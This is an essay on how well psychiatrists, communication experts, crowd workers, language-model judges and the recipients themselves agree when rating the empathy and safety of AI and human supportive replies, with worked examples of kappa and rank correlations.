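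Even then, averaging can still rank replies sensibly. If psychiatrist A wants a referral to professional help and psychiatrist C wants a reminder as well, a reply with both should satisfy them both and get the highest average. A reply with only a referral would rank lower, with a middling average that reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. Averaging is a bigger problem when one psychiatrist rewards what another penalises.

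The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from stable differences of opinion about particular replies and how much came from slips. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with their own scores a week later. The interviews suggest that some of the differences were principled, but people can also find principled reasons for scores they gave quickly.

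### Why OpenAI's 71–77% isn't comparable

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger exercise, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to conversations about serious mental health problems, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability.

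Agreement of 71% among OpenAI's clinicians isn't necessarily far better than an ICC of 0.20, because the percentage isn't corrected for chance. The correction depends on how often clinicians call the replies desirable. If they call half of them desirable, 71% to 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they call 80% desirable, chance alone produces 68% agreement, so kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI doesn't report what share its clinicians called desirable, so both are possible.

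The scales differ too. Two clinicians who would score a reply 4 and 5 for safety can both call it desirable. A percentage counts this as full agreement, while an ICC treats the two scores as different. An ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm were all close to 4 or above, so they may have agreed that most replies were fairly safe even though the ICC was 0.186.

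High percentages of agreement need the same caution. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians, including some trainees, answered detailed questions about 151 simulated conversations between chatbots and people who might be at risk. At least three clinicians rated each conversation. Pairs of them gave exactly the same answer 89.4% of the time overall and 93.1% of the time on questions about supportive conversation. But almost all the chatbots that the study later tested scored near the maximum on the supportive conversation questions. If these were yes-or-no questions and clinicians answered yes 96% of the time, they would match 92% of the time by chance, and 93.1% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.10.

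The clinicians agreed much less about how serious a person's suicide risk was, matching exactly in 65.7% of comparisons. According to Vowels and colleagues, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent". The clinicians were judging the person here, so these differences don't show that they disagreed about the chatbot's reply. Differing views of the risk could still lead them to disagree about the reply, since one that suits someone at high risk may be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

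### Panels that agreed well

Clinicians can agree about safety in conversations about suicide. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between working clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations after practising with its rubric. The developers had reduced the number of questions and arranged them so that each answer determines the next question. The result is good evidence that some disagreement comes from vague questions, but weaker evidence that the clinicians share a view of good care, because people can apply a rule consistently without thinking it is right.

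*CounselBench* contrasts most sharply with the study of the three psychiatrists. Li and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 for empathy, 0.82 for overall quality and 0.72 for toxicity, whereas Jafari and colleagues found −0.024 for empathy. Both teams used the same version of the statistic, but Li and colleagues calculated it separately for each question and then averaged the results.

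Differences in the replies probably explain part of the gap. In *CounselBench*, the professionals read four answers to each question, and average empathy scores ranged from 2.72 for human therapists to 4.22 for Llama 3.3. It is easier to agree that a warm answer is better than a curt one than to rank several polite AI replies. *CounselBench* also took its questions from popular posts on Counsel Chat, while Jafari and colleagues wrote many of theirs to suggest serious illness.

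Even so, 0.83 is surprisingly high for 100 professionals with 32 kinds of licence and degree, and well above what three communication scholars achieved on most questions in the study by Kumar and colleagues. But Li and colleagues did not calculate alpha for whether an answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give, which is the item closest to the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. The high figures therefore don't show that clinicians agree about what an AI should leave to them.

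A large dataset of expert ratings may not show how well the experts agree with one another. Badawi and colleagues had three people with psychiatric training rate ten replies in each of 1,000 conversations, but their ICCs compare the human ratings with those of AI judges, after averaging each model's scores over all the conversations. They don't report how well the three people agreed. The total reading time they give, 80 to 170 hours, is about what one person would need to read everything once, so the three may have divided the conversations between them, in which case nobody could calculate their agreement.

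## Do experts or crowd workers come closer to the recipient's own rating?

In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers came closer than communication experts to the ratings given by the people who had received the replies. On a typical item, weighted kappa with the recipients was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts. But the comparison covers only 50 conversations. Kappa also drops when one group gives lower scores overall, so the experts may have been better at telling good replies from bad than 0.11 suggests. The experts were the two senior communication professors and the junior scholar described earlier, so we can't tell from this result how clinicians would have done.

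### Four collections, 21 questions

The 200 conversations came in equal parts from four collections, each with its own questions.

| Collection | What the raters read | Items | Scale | Crowd ratings per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats in which one crowd worker tells another about a bad experience | 3 | 1–5 | 2 |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 3 | 0–2 | 1 |
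| Perceived Empathy | An account of a difficult situation and a stranger's written reply | 9 | 1–7 | 2–4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which a person comforts an AI playing someone with trouble at work | 6 | 1–5 | 2–11 |

People wrote all the supportive messages. The experts had a brief overview of each collection and answered the same questions as the crowd workers, giving 1,050 ratings each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered these questions. The three models behaved similarly, so the main comparisons use only Gemini.

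Across the 21 items, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The preprint's discussion section gives the last figure as 0.20, but its results section gives 0.33, which matches the median of the values in its table.) Kumar and colleagues regard 0.58 as a cautious estimate of what experts can achieve. Communication researchers normally train coders together until they agree, and the three experts had no such training for this task.

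### Questions and advice are easier to judge than understanding

The table shows ten of the 21 items. The first column of figures gives the middle value for the three expert pairs. The other two compare the experts' median score with Gemini's and with the crowd's average.

| What raters judged | Expert with expert | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice or help | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
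| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Asks questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
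| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed more when they could point to a question or advice in the text than when they had to infer understanding. This helps explain why they agreed so much more than the three psychiatrists who rated AI replies, whose best single-rater agreement, 0.295, was about as low as the communication experts' worst. Several of the psychiatrists' scales called for broad predictions. To score the likelihood of harm, for example, a rater has to imagine who is reading and what that person will do next. The psychiatrists' best result was for active listening, which Jafari and colleagues defined largely by reflection and paraphrasing, both of which a rater can look for in the text.

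The psychiatrists also seem to have understood some scales differently from one another. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries were closely correlated (0.90), while psychiatrist C's were almost unrelated (0.05). The communication experts also made little distinction between items. In the Perceived Empathy collection, each expert's scores on eight of the nine items were at least 90% predictable from that expert's other scores. But the experts still agreed with one another because their overall impressions of a reply were similar.

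*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) offers a cleaner test of how the question affects agreement, because the same four raters judged the same 449 days of AI replies for each question. Their single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the stage a model had reached in recognising the delusion, and 0.37 for emotional support. Defined stages were evidently easier to rate consistently than "emotional support", although the models may also have differed more from one another in recognition than in support.

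Wording can't account for the whole difference between the psychiatrists and the communication experts. The experts also had to make a broad prediction, whether a reply would make someone feel understood, and they reached 0.60 on it. The difference is probably partly due to the material, because the experts read messages by ordinary people, which varied more in quality than the AI replies the psychiatrists read. One of the three experts had also trained with another, so those two may have learned to judge messages in similar ways.

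### Why crowd workers gave higher scores

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 items. In the EPITOME collection, crowd workers found strong signs of understanding in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found them in 20%.

The ratings of one reply to a lonely Reddit user show how such a gap can arise. The supporter wrote "Being alone is difficult", mentioned having reconnected with an old friend, and asked "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts scored the question as weak exploration because it was superficial and left the lonely person to find support. They also scored understanding as weak, and found it only in "Being alone is difficult". The crowd worker gave both exploration and understanding the maximum score, and cited the mention of the old friend as evidence of understanding.

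Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers judge a message by its intention and give its writer the benefit of the doubt. This explanation fits the Lend an Ear chats particularly well. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

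It fits the Reddit example less well. Under EPITOME, describing a similar experience counts as strong understanding, so the worker who gave credit for the old friend was arguably applying the scheme correctly. The crowd workers on this collection had practised with the scheme for up to an hour, whereas the experts had only read an overview. Some of the crowd workers' apparent generosity may therefore come from the two groups understanding the rules differently.

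The workers' practice may have helped more than Kumar and colleagues allow. They conclude that training doesn't close the gap with experts, and note that on whether a reply explores the person's feelings, even trained workers agreed with the experts less (0.51) than the experts agreed with one another (0.76). But on warmth, the trained workers matched the experts' median score better than the experts matched one another. Averaged over EPITOME's three items, both kinds of agreement come to 0.53. In the other three collections, the crowd's average agreement with the experts was much lower, between 0.23 and 0.35. EPITOME's short exchanges and three-point scale may have contributed to the higher agreement, so this is only weak evidence that an hour of practice helps.

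### What the recipients reported

Only the Perceived Empathy collection includes recipients' own ratings of the replies. Recipients reported how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts and crowd workers predicted those six feelings.

The experts' predictions were far closer to one another than to the recipients' reports. On these six items, the typical pair of experts had a kappa between 0.55 and 0.65, but the experts' median kappa with the recipients was 0.11. Their professional background gave the experts a shared idea of what makes a person feel understood, but that idea mostly didn't match these recipients' scores.

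Judging a message by the thought behind it may help a rater predict the recipient's own rating. If Ruth feels less alone because a stranger took the trouble to write, she may report feeling cared for even though the message asked her no questions and offered premature advice. A communication professor who marked the message down for those faults would then predict her rating badly, despite applying the theory correctly.

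*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) describes deliberately hiring two laypeople as raters, on the grounds that their judgements are closer to a patient's experience. The figures from Kumar and colleagues give that choice some support, but 0.33 is low. Outsiders of any kind often misread what someone feels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, outside raters' labels for participants' emotions agreed only slightly with the participants' own, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

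The gap between 0.33 and 0.11 calls for caution. With 50 conversations, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.14, so another sample could easily give different figures. The six items overlap so heavily that they amount to little more than one test. The recipients were also crowd workers, recruited through the same kind of platform, and may have shared the crowd raters' habits in filling in a scale. Therapy clients might have agreed with the experts more often.

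Kumar and colleagues offer a more sceptical explanation. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and crowd workers scored generously too. If both groups were being polite, their ratings would be similar even if crowd workers had no particular insight into how recipients felt.

### How generous scoring affects kappa

An invented example shows how much of the gap politeness could explain. Four recipients each rate the reply they received on a seven-point scale, and three groups of observers predict those ratings.

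| Reply | Recipient | Crowd workers | Experts | Generous guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted kappa with recipients | | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation with recipients | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The experts rate every reply exactly two points lower than the crowd workers do. Both groups therefore put the replies in the same order and are equally good at identifying the ones that recipients liked, but kappa, which measures agreement with the recipients' own ratings, is five times as high for the crowd workers.

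Kappa compares the squared gaps between two sets of scores with the gaps expected by chance. The crowd workers' squared gaps from the recipients are 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Pairing the same scores at random would give an average of 1, so their kappa is 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.50. The experts' squared gaps average 4.5 and random pairing would give 5, so their kappa is 1 − 4.5/5, or 0.10. Their kappa is low mainly because they score the replies about two points too low, which outweighs their modest skill.

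The generous guessers average 6, just as the recipients do, but their scores have nothing to do with which replies the recipients liked. Their kappa is zero. So a shared habit of scoring high can't produce agreement by itself. It only spares a group the penalty that the experts pay. The general formula makes this plain:

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{V_X + V_Y + (M_X - M_Y)^2}$$

X and Y are the two sets of scores, V is the variance of each set, and M is its average. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets rise and fall together. If the covariance is zero, kappa is zero, wherever the scores lie on the scale. A positive kappa of this kind can't be larger than the ordinary correlation between the two sets.

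With the real figures, this gives a correlation of at least 0.33 between crowd workers' scores and recipients' scores on a typical item. Crowd workers could therefore tell, to some extent, which replies recipients liked. Uniform politeness that adds a point or two to every score can't explain this correlation.

Politeness could still explain why the experts did worse. Suppose the experts ordered the replies as well as the crowd did, all the scores had the same spread, and the crowd's average matched the recipients'. For kappa to fall from 0.33 to 0.11, the experts' average would have to be two standard deviations below the recipients'. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, recipients might average 6, for example, and experts 3.6. That is a large difference, but it is possible with recipients' ratings bunched at the top of the scale. A smaller difference in average ratings would explain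 only part of the drop in kappa.

### Would ranking the replies settle it?

A researcher could separate the two explanations by computing a rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, between the recipients' scores and those of each group of observers. These statistics use only the order of the scores, so being uniformly two points stricter doesn't lower a group's correlation. In medical imaging, where researchers face the same choice of statistic, *Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis* notes that bias between raters affects kappa, while Spearman's correlation adjusts for it.

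If the experts' rank correlation with recipients were as high as the crowd's, strict scoring would explain the experts' low kappa. If the crowd's correlation were still higher, crowd workers would really be better at telling which replies made people feel understood. Kumar and colleagues have published their data, so this can be tested without new raters.

Each recipient rated only one reply, so a 7 may mean an excellent message or an easily pleased person, and observers can't tell which from the text. This noise lowers both experts' and crowd workers' measured agreement with recipients. Politeness may also vary with the reply. If recipients and crowd workers both feel obliged to reward a message that obviously took effort, they will rank the replies similarly whether or not the messages helped. Asking each recipient to choose between several replies to their own problem would deal with the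 first problem and reduce the second, because they couldn't favor every reply out of politeness.

A newer experiment by the same group used forced choices, but only with observers. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues showed 150 laypeople pairs of conversations and asked which supporter communicated more empathically. Their choices produced a ranking close to the one from a language model's choices between pairs (rank correlation 0.85) and fairly close to the one from the model's scores on the six Lend an Ear items (0.75). Those items come from communication theory, so laypeople seem to order conversations much as the theory does when they can't give everyone a high score.

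That supports the idea that laypeople and experts differ more in how high they score conversations than in how they rank them. But the researchers had picked conversations from every tenth of the model's ranking, so many pairs were easy to tell apart. Laypeople chose the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time when the two were ten points apart on the model's overall scale, 73% at five points, and 51%, close to chance, at one point. An AI played the people in trouble, so no recipient could confirm that either ranking was right.

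### Language models as raters

The comparison between the models and the experts slightly favours the models. Gemini's 0.60 is its agreement with the median of three experts, which is a steadier target than the single expert used for an expert's 0.58. A fourth expert who agreed with each of the three at 0.58 would reach about 0.67 with their average. The crowd was also compared with the median of three experts, but its agreement was only 0.33. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than laypeople.

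Unlike the crowd workers, Gemini also received several pages of instructions on empathic communication, with advice such as validating feelings before offering solutions, and three sample conversations from each collection with the experts' scores. The researchers were therefore partly testing how well a model could learn these particular experts' standards. That ability is useful to a developer who wants to extend expert ratings to thousands of conversations, but it isn't independent evidence that the experts were right.

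The models did worst at judging whether a supporter had dismissed the person's emotions. Experts agreed with each other moderately well on this, but Gemini's kappa with them was 0.17, and none of the three models scored above 0.14 in a separate comparison of prompts. A model that is excellent at counting questions could therefore still miss a belittling reply.

Other studies also mostly find that language models agree with experts more about features of the text than about feeling. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared a group of language models with one psychologist on 173 items. The intraclass correlation was 0.69 for boundaries and 0.53 for advice, but 0.18 for empathy and 0.06 for tone. Because there was only one psychologist, we can't tell how much of this reflects one person's taste. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between models and experts across 13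 studies, mostly on other medical tasks, but GPT-4o reached only 0.48 when rating the safety of counselling replies.

The division isn't fixed, though. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model agreed with trained lay raters at 0.75 on whether therapists conveyed understanding, its best result among four aspects of empathy. Kumar's experts had found this one of the hardest things to agree on, but the lay raters had learned a common set of rules. Kumar's coauthor Matthew Groh told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that model judges are "only as reliable as the framework is", and the therapy result supports this.

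Models can also score replies higher than people do. In the study by Badawi and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the empathy of AI replies 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale than the psychiatrically trained raters did, a larger gap than Claude's, though it also ranked the systems in much the same order as they did. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave all of one system's replies a 5 on three measures, so those scores can't be used to rank the replies. Crowd workers, who were looking for emotional validation, judged some of those replies very differently.

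Kumar and colleagues don't compare the models with recipients. On the six feelings that recipients reported, Gemini agreed fairly well with the experts (0.45 to 0.63) and hardly at all with the crowd (0.06 to 0.13). The crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, so a model that scores like the experts may well be further from the recipients than the crowd is.

A little evidence shows how model ratings relate to users' own ratings. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a language model scored 237 conversations between users and a chatbot that coached them to exercise. The model's scores for warmth had a rank correlation of 0.25 with how useful users found the chatbot's suggestions, and 0.16 with how strongly they intended to follow them. Its scores for expressed understanding correlated only with usefulness, and more weakly (0.14). These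 users were rating advice about exercise, and people in distress might respond more strongly to warmth or notice sooner when it was insincere.

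## What do recipients say when the reply is meant for them?

People with a real problem tend to rate an AI's reply above one from an untrained stranger, much as outside raters do. But telling recipients that a reply comes from AI lowers their ratings by about as much as the AI's writing raises them. When people can choose who answers, they choose a person somewhat more often than an AI.

### The reply and the label

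In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to record themselves describing a complex situation they were dealing with. One woman was torn about sending her son to live with his father, and another participant couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy a new one. About half the participants then received a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The rest received one from another participant, who had instructions to make them feel understood. The researchers kept the replies similar in length. They told some recipients that the reply came from Bing Chat and others that it came from a person, and for about half the recipients this was false.

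Recipients rated from 1 to 7 how far the reply gave them the same six feelings, such as being understood and cared for, as in Kumar and colleagues' Perceived Empathy collection, which seems to come from this experiment. The average of the six ratings is their score for feeling heard. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, re-runs the published data from 455 recipients and gives these differences:

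| What recipients rated | AI reply compared with human reply | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| How accurately the reply captured what they said | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| How well the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Recipients felt more heard when AI wrote the reply (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.83) and less heard when the reply was labelled as AI (−0.94 to −0.43). Neither effect seems to depend on the other (p = 0.94), so adding them gives average ratings of about 6.1 for an AI reply labelled as human, 5.5 for a human reply labelled as human, 5.4 for an AI reply labelled as AI, and 4.8 for a human reply labelled as AI.

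So when the labels are honest, the AI's advantage disappears. In a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, Wakslak said that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". This changes how we should read the many studies in which raters didn't know who had written each reply. Those studies compare only the texts, but someone who opens a chatbot nearly always knows that an AI is answering. The human writers here also had no training, so matching them is a modest achievement.

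The label made the least difference to accuracy and the most to connection. This makes sense because the truck owner can check a summary of the problem against the facts, whoever wrote it, while feeling connected depends much more on there being a person behind the reply.

The penalty also varied with people's opinion of Bing Chat, which they rated from −3 to 3. In the re-analysis, people with a neutral opinion felt 0.90 points less heard when the reply was labelled as AI, while people at +2 felt only about 0.08 points less heard. A reply that someone liked may also have improved their opinion of Bing Chat, so the opinion isn't necessarily the cause of the smaller penalty, and the result doesn't show that the penalty will fade as people get used to chatbots.

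Recipients also reported their feelings after reading. Those who got an AI-written reply were slightly less distressed and more hopeful, by about 0.3 points on each scale, and the label had no significant effect on either feeling. These reports come closer to measuring benefit than a rating of the reply does. However, the re-analysis tested eleven feelings, and who wrote the reply made a significant difference only to these two (p = 0.024 and 0.031). With that many tests, one or two such results could easily be chance.

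### Believing that a person wrote it

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) used AI to write every reply, to isolate the effect of who people thought had written it. Across nine experiments, 6,282 people described emotional situations and were told that either a person or an AI had written the reply they received. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The effect held for short and long replies, quick and delayed ones, and different language models.

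Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI, and the more they suspected it, the less empathy and support they felt. A helper who secretly sends a chatbot's words may therefore come across as less empathetic and supportive if the recipient suspects it, even without confirmation.

The label mattered mainly for responses that shared the person's emotion or expressed care, which fits the results of the Bing Chat experiment. "I'm so sad for you" is a claim about the writer's feelings. If the writer can't be sad, a recipient who knows that has good reason to give the claim less weight. Calling the label effect a bias, as Yin does in the USC release, therefore seems too simple. Part of feeling heard is believing that somebody heard you, and an AI label contradicts that belief even when the wording of the reply is the same.

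A "human" or "AI" label may matter less to how people feel after a long conversation than after a single reply. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people disclosed their feelings during a 25-minute conversation and benefited emotionally whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. Putting a problem into words may help in itself, which would make the listener's identity less important.

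### Choosing a person, rating the AI higher

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them, a choice that researchers make in most experiments. In three of their four experiments, people imagined themselves in short scenes, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each scene they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that actually came from that source. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in all but the third experiment, which reused replies by GPT-4, selected laypeople and helpline volunteers from the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

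In the fourth experiment, each of 148 crowd workers described six situations from their own life, three good and three bad, and chose a human or an AI responder for each. The researchers then picked one situation for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen AI, and got a reply to each from the chosen source. The human replies came from other crowd workers. Participants could return about eight hours later to read the replies.

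| Experiment | Whose situation | Human writers | Choices of a human | AI's lead on feeling heard (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Imagined | Selected laypeople and helpline volunteers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Their own | Crowd workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first figure in the last column comes from a broader score that also covers how empathetic the reply was. In every experiment, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher.

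The AI's lead was much smaller against better human writers. Outside raters who saw accurate labels had rated GPT-4 0.27 to 0.50 points above the same selected writers on a five-point scale. Participants who imagined being the recipient rated it only about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. The two studies used different questions, so this comparison is rough, but the AI evidently looks better when it is compared with research assistants.

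The lead of 0.26 for people's own situations comes only from the 119 participants who had chosen each source at least once and came back to read both replies. They read the AI's reply to a problem they had wanted an AI to answer, and the person's reply to a different problem. Anyone who always chose a human never saw an AI reply. The lead therefore shows that people who sometimes want an AI are pleased with its replies, but it may not apply to people who never want one. This selection could also explain why the AI led here under honest labels, while Bing Chat only tied. GPT-4o may also have written better replies than Bing Chat.

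Participants even thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Each extra point of perceived effort was associated with feeling heard by 0.89 points more. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person. A long, attentive message looks like work, and it's hard to see what else a question about effort could mean when the writer is a machine.

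### How both answers can be sincere

The rating and the choice measure different things, so a mismatch between them doesn't have to mean that people don't know what they want, or that they claim to prefer humans because it sounds better.

Suppose Ruth gives a chatbot's reply a 6 for making her feel cared for and her neighbour's clumsier reply a 5. She may still want to tell the neighbour about her sister, because the neighbour gave up part of an evening to write and may one day need the same kindness from her. Ruth values these things, but her scores barely reflect them. If they matter more to her than the one-point difference, she should choose the neighbour, and her scores and her choice are both honest.

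The participants in these experiments had less reason to choose a person, since their human responder was a stranger who would never write again. Some may have chosen a person on principle, or because they didn't want a company's software to have their story. Others may have misjudged how much they would like a chatbot's reply. They had to choose before reading it, and someone who expects a chatbot to be cold can be pleasantly surprised.

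If people forecast badly, they should switch to AI after a few good replies, but if they want a human reader for its own sake, better replies won't change their minds. A study could test this by showing people a human reply and an AI reply to their own problem, honestly labelled, and then asking who they would like to write to next. In the harassment study by Bergner and colleagues, most participants chose GPT-4o's reply as their favourite, but this can't settle the question because they were choosing among replies they had already read.

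Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research also consistently chose people when they wanted emotional engagement. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that they would even wait days or weeks for a human response when a chatbot could answer immediately. That suggests a strong preference, though people might also wait because they wrongly expect the human response to be far better.

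In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, the preference was only mild. About a quarter of the people who described their own situations chose AI for most of them, and another quarter split their choices evenly. A mild preference is easier to reconcile with a small difference in ratings than the paper's word "paradox" implies. Wenger and colleagues also conclude that people "benefit" from AI empathy when they experience it, but they measured how people rated the replies.

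### From turn to turn and person to person

Recipients who see only a single reply can't correct a misunderstanding or find out whether the AI remembers what they said earlier. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) studied longer exchanges in *SENSE-7*. They had 109 information workers hold 695 conversations with general-purpose language models about personal and work matters. The users rated the AI's empathy after each reply and again for the whole conversation.

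The ratings cover seven aspects of the AI's behaviour. Some apply to any reply, such as whether the AI understood the user's feelings and point of view, responded appropriately, and showed interest and a wish to help. Others depend on context that a single reply may not show, such as whether the AI kept track of what the user had said earlier and took their wider situation into account. Users particularly valued being understood and getting a tailored response.

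A single poor turn substantially lowered the rating of a whole conversation, and users also reported less engagement. Conversations with different models were about equally long, so length doesn't explain this. If an AI's five replies are rated 5, 5, 1, 5 and 5, the average is a good 4.2, but the user may mostly remember the reply in which the AI forgot that her mother had died. The study didn't introduce the poor turns deliberately, though, so a user who was already losing patience may have marked down both the turn and the conversation.

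Users also differed in how much empathy they wanted from the AI. Those who habitually made more use of cognitive reappraisal, which means managing feelings by thinking about a situation in a new way, wanted less empathy when they discussed personal or work problems. Two users with the same problem could therefore rate a very sympathetic reply differently, and both ratings would be correct.

The users' explanations of their ratings often mentioned expectations they had never typed into the conversation, which limits how well anyone with only the transcript can match those ratings. Suh and colleagues asked a language model to predict users' ratings on a five-level scale in 672 of the conversations. It picked the right level 48.7% of the time, though always guessing the most common level might do nearly as well. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings. The model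 did much better with examples that suited the conversation than without them.

These were office workers trying out AI systems, and many of their conversations may have involved little distress. People in a crisis may be less forgiving of a poor reply, or may hardly notice one if only the AI is available.

### Outsiders scoring the same replies

Few datasets contain both recipients' and outsiders' scores for the same replies. The Bing Chat experiment is one of them, because crowd workers later read the AI and human replies and predicted how heard the recipients would feel.

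The crowd workers' average predictions were very close to the recipients' own average ratings. They predicted 5.64 for the AI replies and 5.13 for the human ones, and recipients gave 5.74 and 5.17. Outsiders can therefore judge well which of two sources makes people feel more heard, at least when the difference is this large. They wouldn't have predicted the tie between AI and human replies when both were honestly labeled, because that depends on what recipients believe about the writer.

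For individual replies, the outsiders' scores were much less informative. The crowd workers also rated features of each reply, and *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* correlates sixteen of these ratings with how heard the recipient felt. The highest correlation was 0.19, for a rating labelled "motivation" in the data. Emotional support isn't among the sixteen, but the page's other output implies a correlation of about the same size. The correlation for practical help was −0.02. The crowd workers had seen considerably more practical help in the human replies (4.31 against 3.28), but this made no difference to whether the recipient felt heard.

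The correlation of 0.19 may understate how well the outsiders judged what mattered to recipients. Each recipient rated only one reply, which makes their scores noisy, and the labels added variation that the outsiders couldn't have predicted from the words. If the outsiders' ratings and the recipients' scores each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave most of the variation in recipients' experience unexplained.

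The averages were accurate because individual differences cancel out with more than 200 recipients in each group. Outsiders may be able to tell a developer which of two models makes people feel more heard, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular reply worked for Ruth.

### When nearly everyone gives a high score

Recipients' ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. In the Bing Chat experiment, recipients who thought a person had written to them gave an average of 5.81 out of 7, whoever the real writer was. If most people give a 6 or a 7, many scores are tied and there is little room to show that one reply was better than another.

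Ties can also mislead researchers who check a rating method against human scores. This happened with ESConv, a public collection of text conversations between people with a problem and human supporters. Its recipients rated their supporters and reported how intense their emotion was before and after the conversation. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a human rating of ESConv conversations with scores from language models using a rubric for emotional support. The rank correlation was about 0.40, but Kendall's tau, which handles ties properly, was only 0.15. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to human scores bunched at the top of a five-point scale.

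The problem lies in a common shortcut for Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations and *d* is the difference between a conversation's ranks on the two measures. Suppose a model ranks ten conversations from 1 to 10, and all ten people give their supporter a 5. The human scores don't vary, so there is nothing to correlate. But the ten conversations share the average rank of 5.5, the squared differences add up to 82.5, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.50. If eight of the ten people give a 5 and the other two scores are unrelated to the model's ranking, the formula still gives about 0.25 on average.

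Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation even without ties, so ties may not explain the whole drop from 0.40 to 0.15. The human scores in this comparison also apparently came from supporters rating themselves for relevance. The comparison therefore shows how crowding affects a correlation, but not how well the models' rubric matches recipients' experience of the support.

Huang and colleagues respond to such problems by relying less on human ratings. They argue that people judge emotional support too inconsistently to provide a standard, and they test their rubric partly by checking whether different families of language models agree when using it. This helps identify an erratic judge, but models can share a bias, just as a panel of clinicians can.

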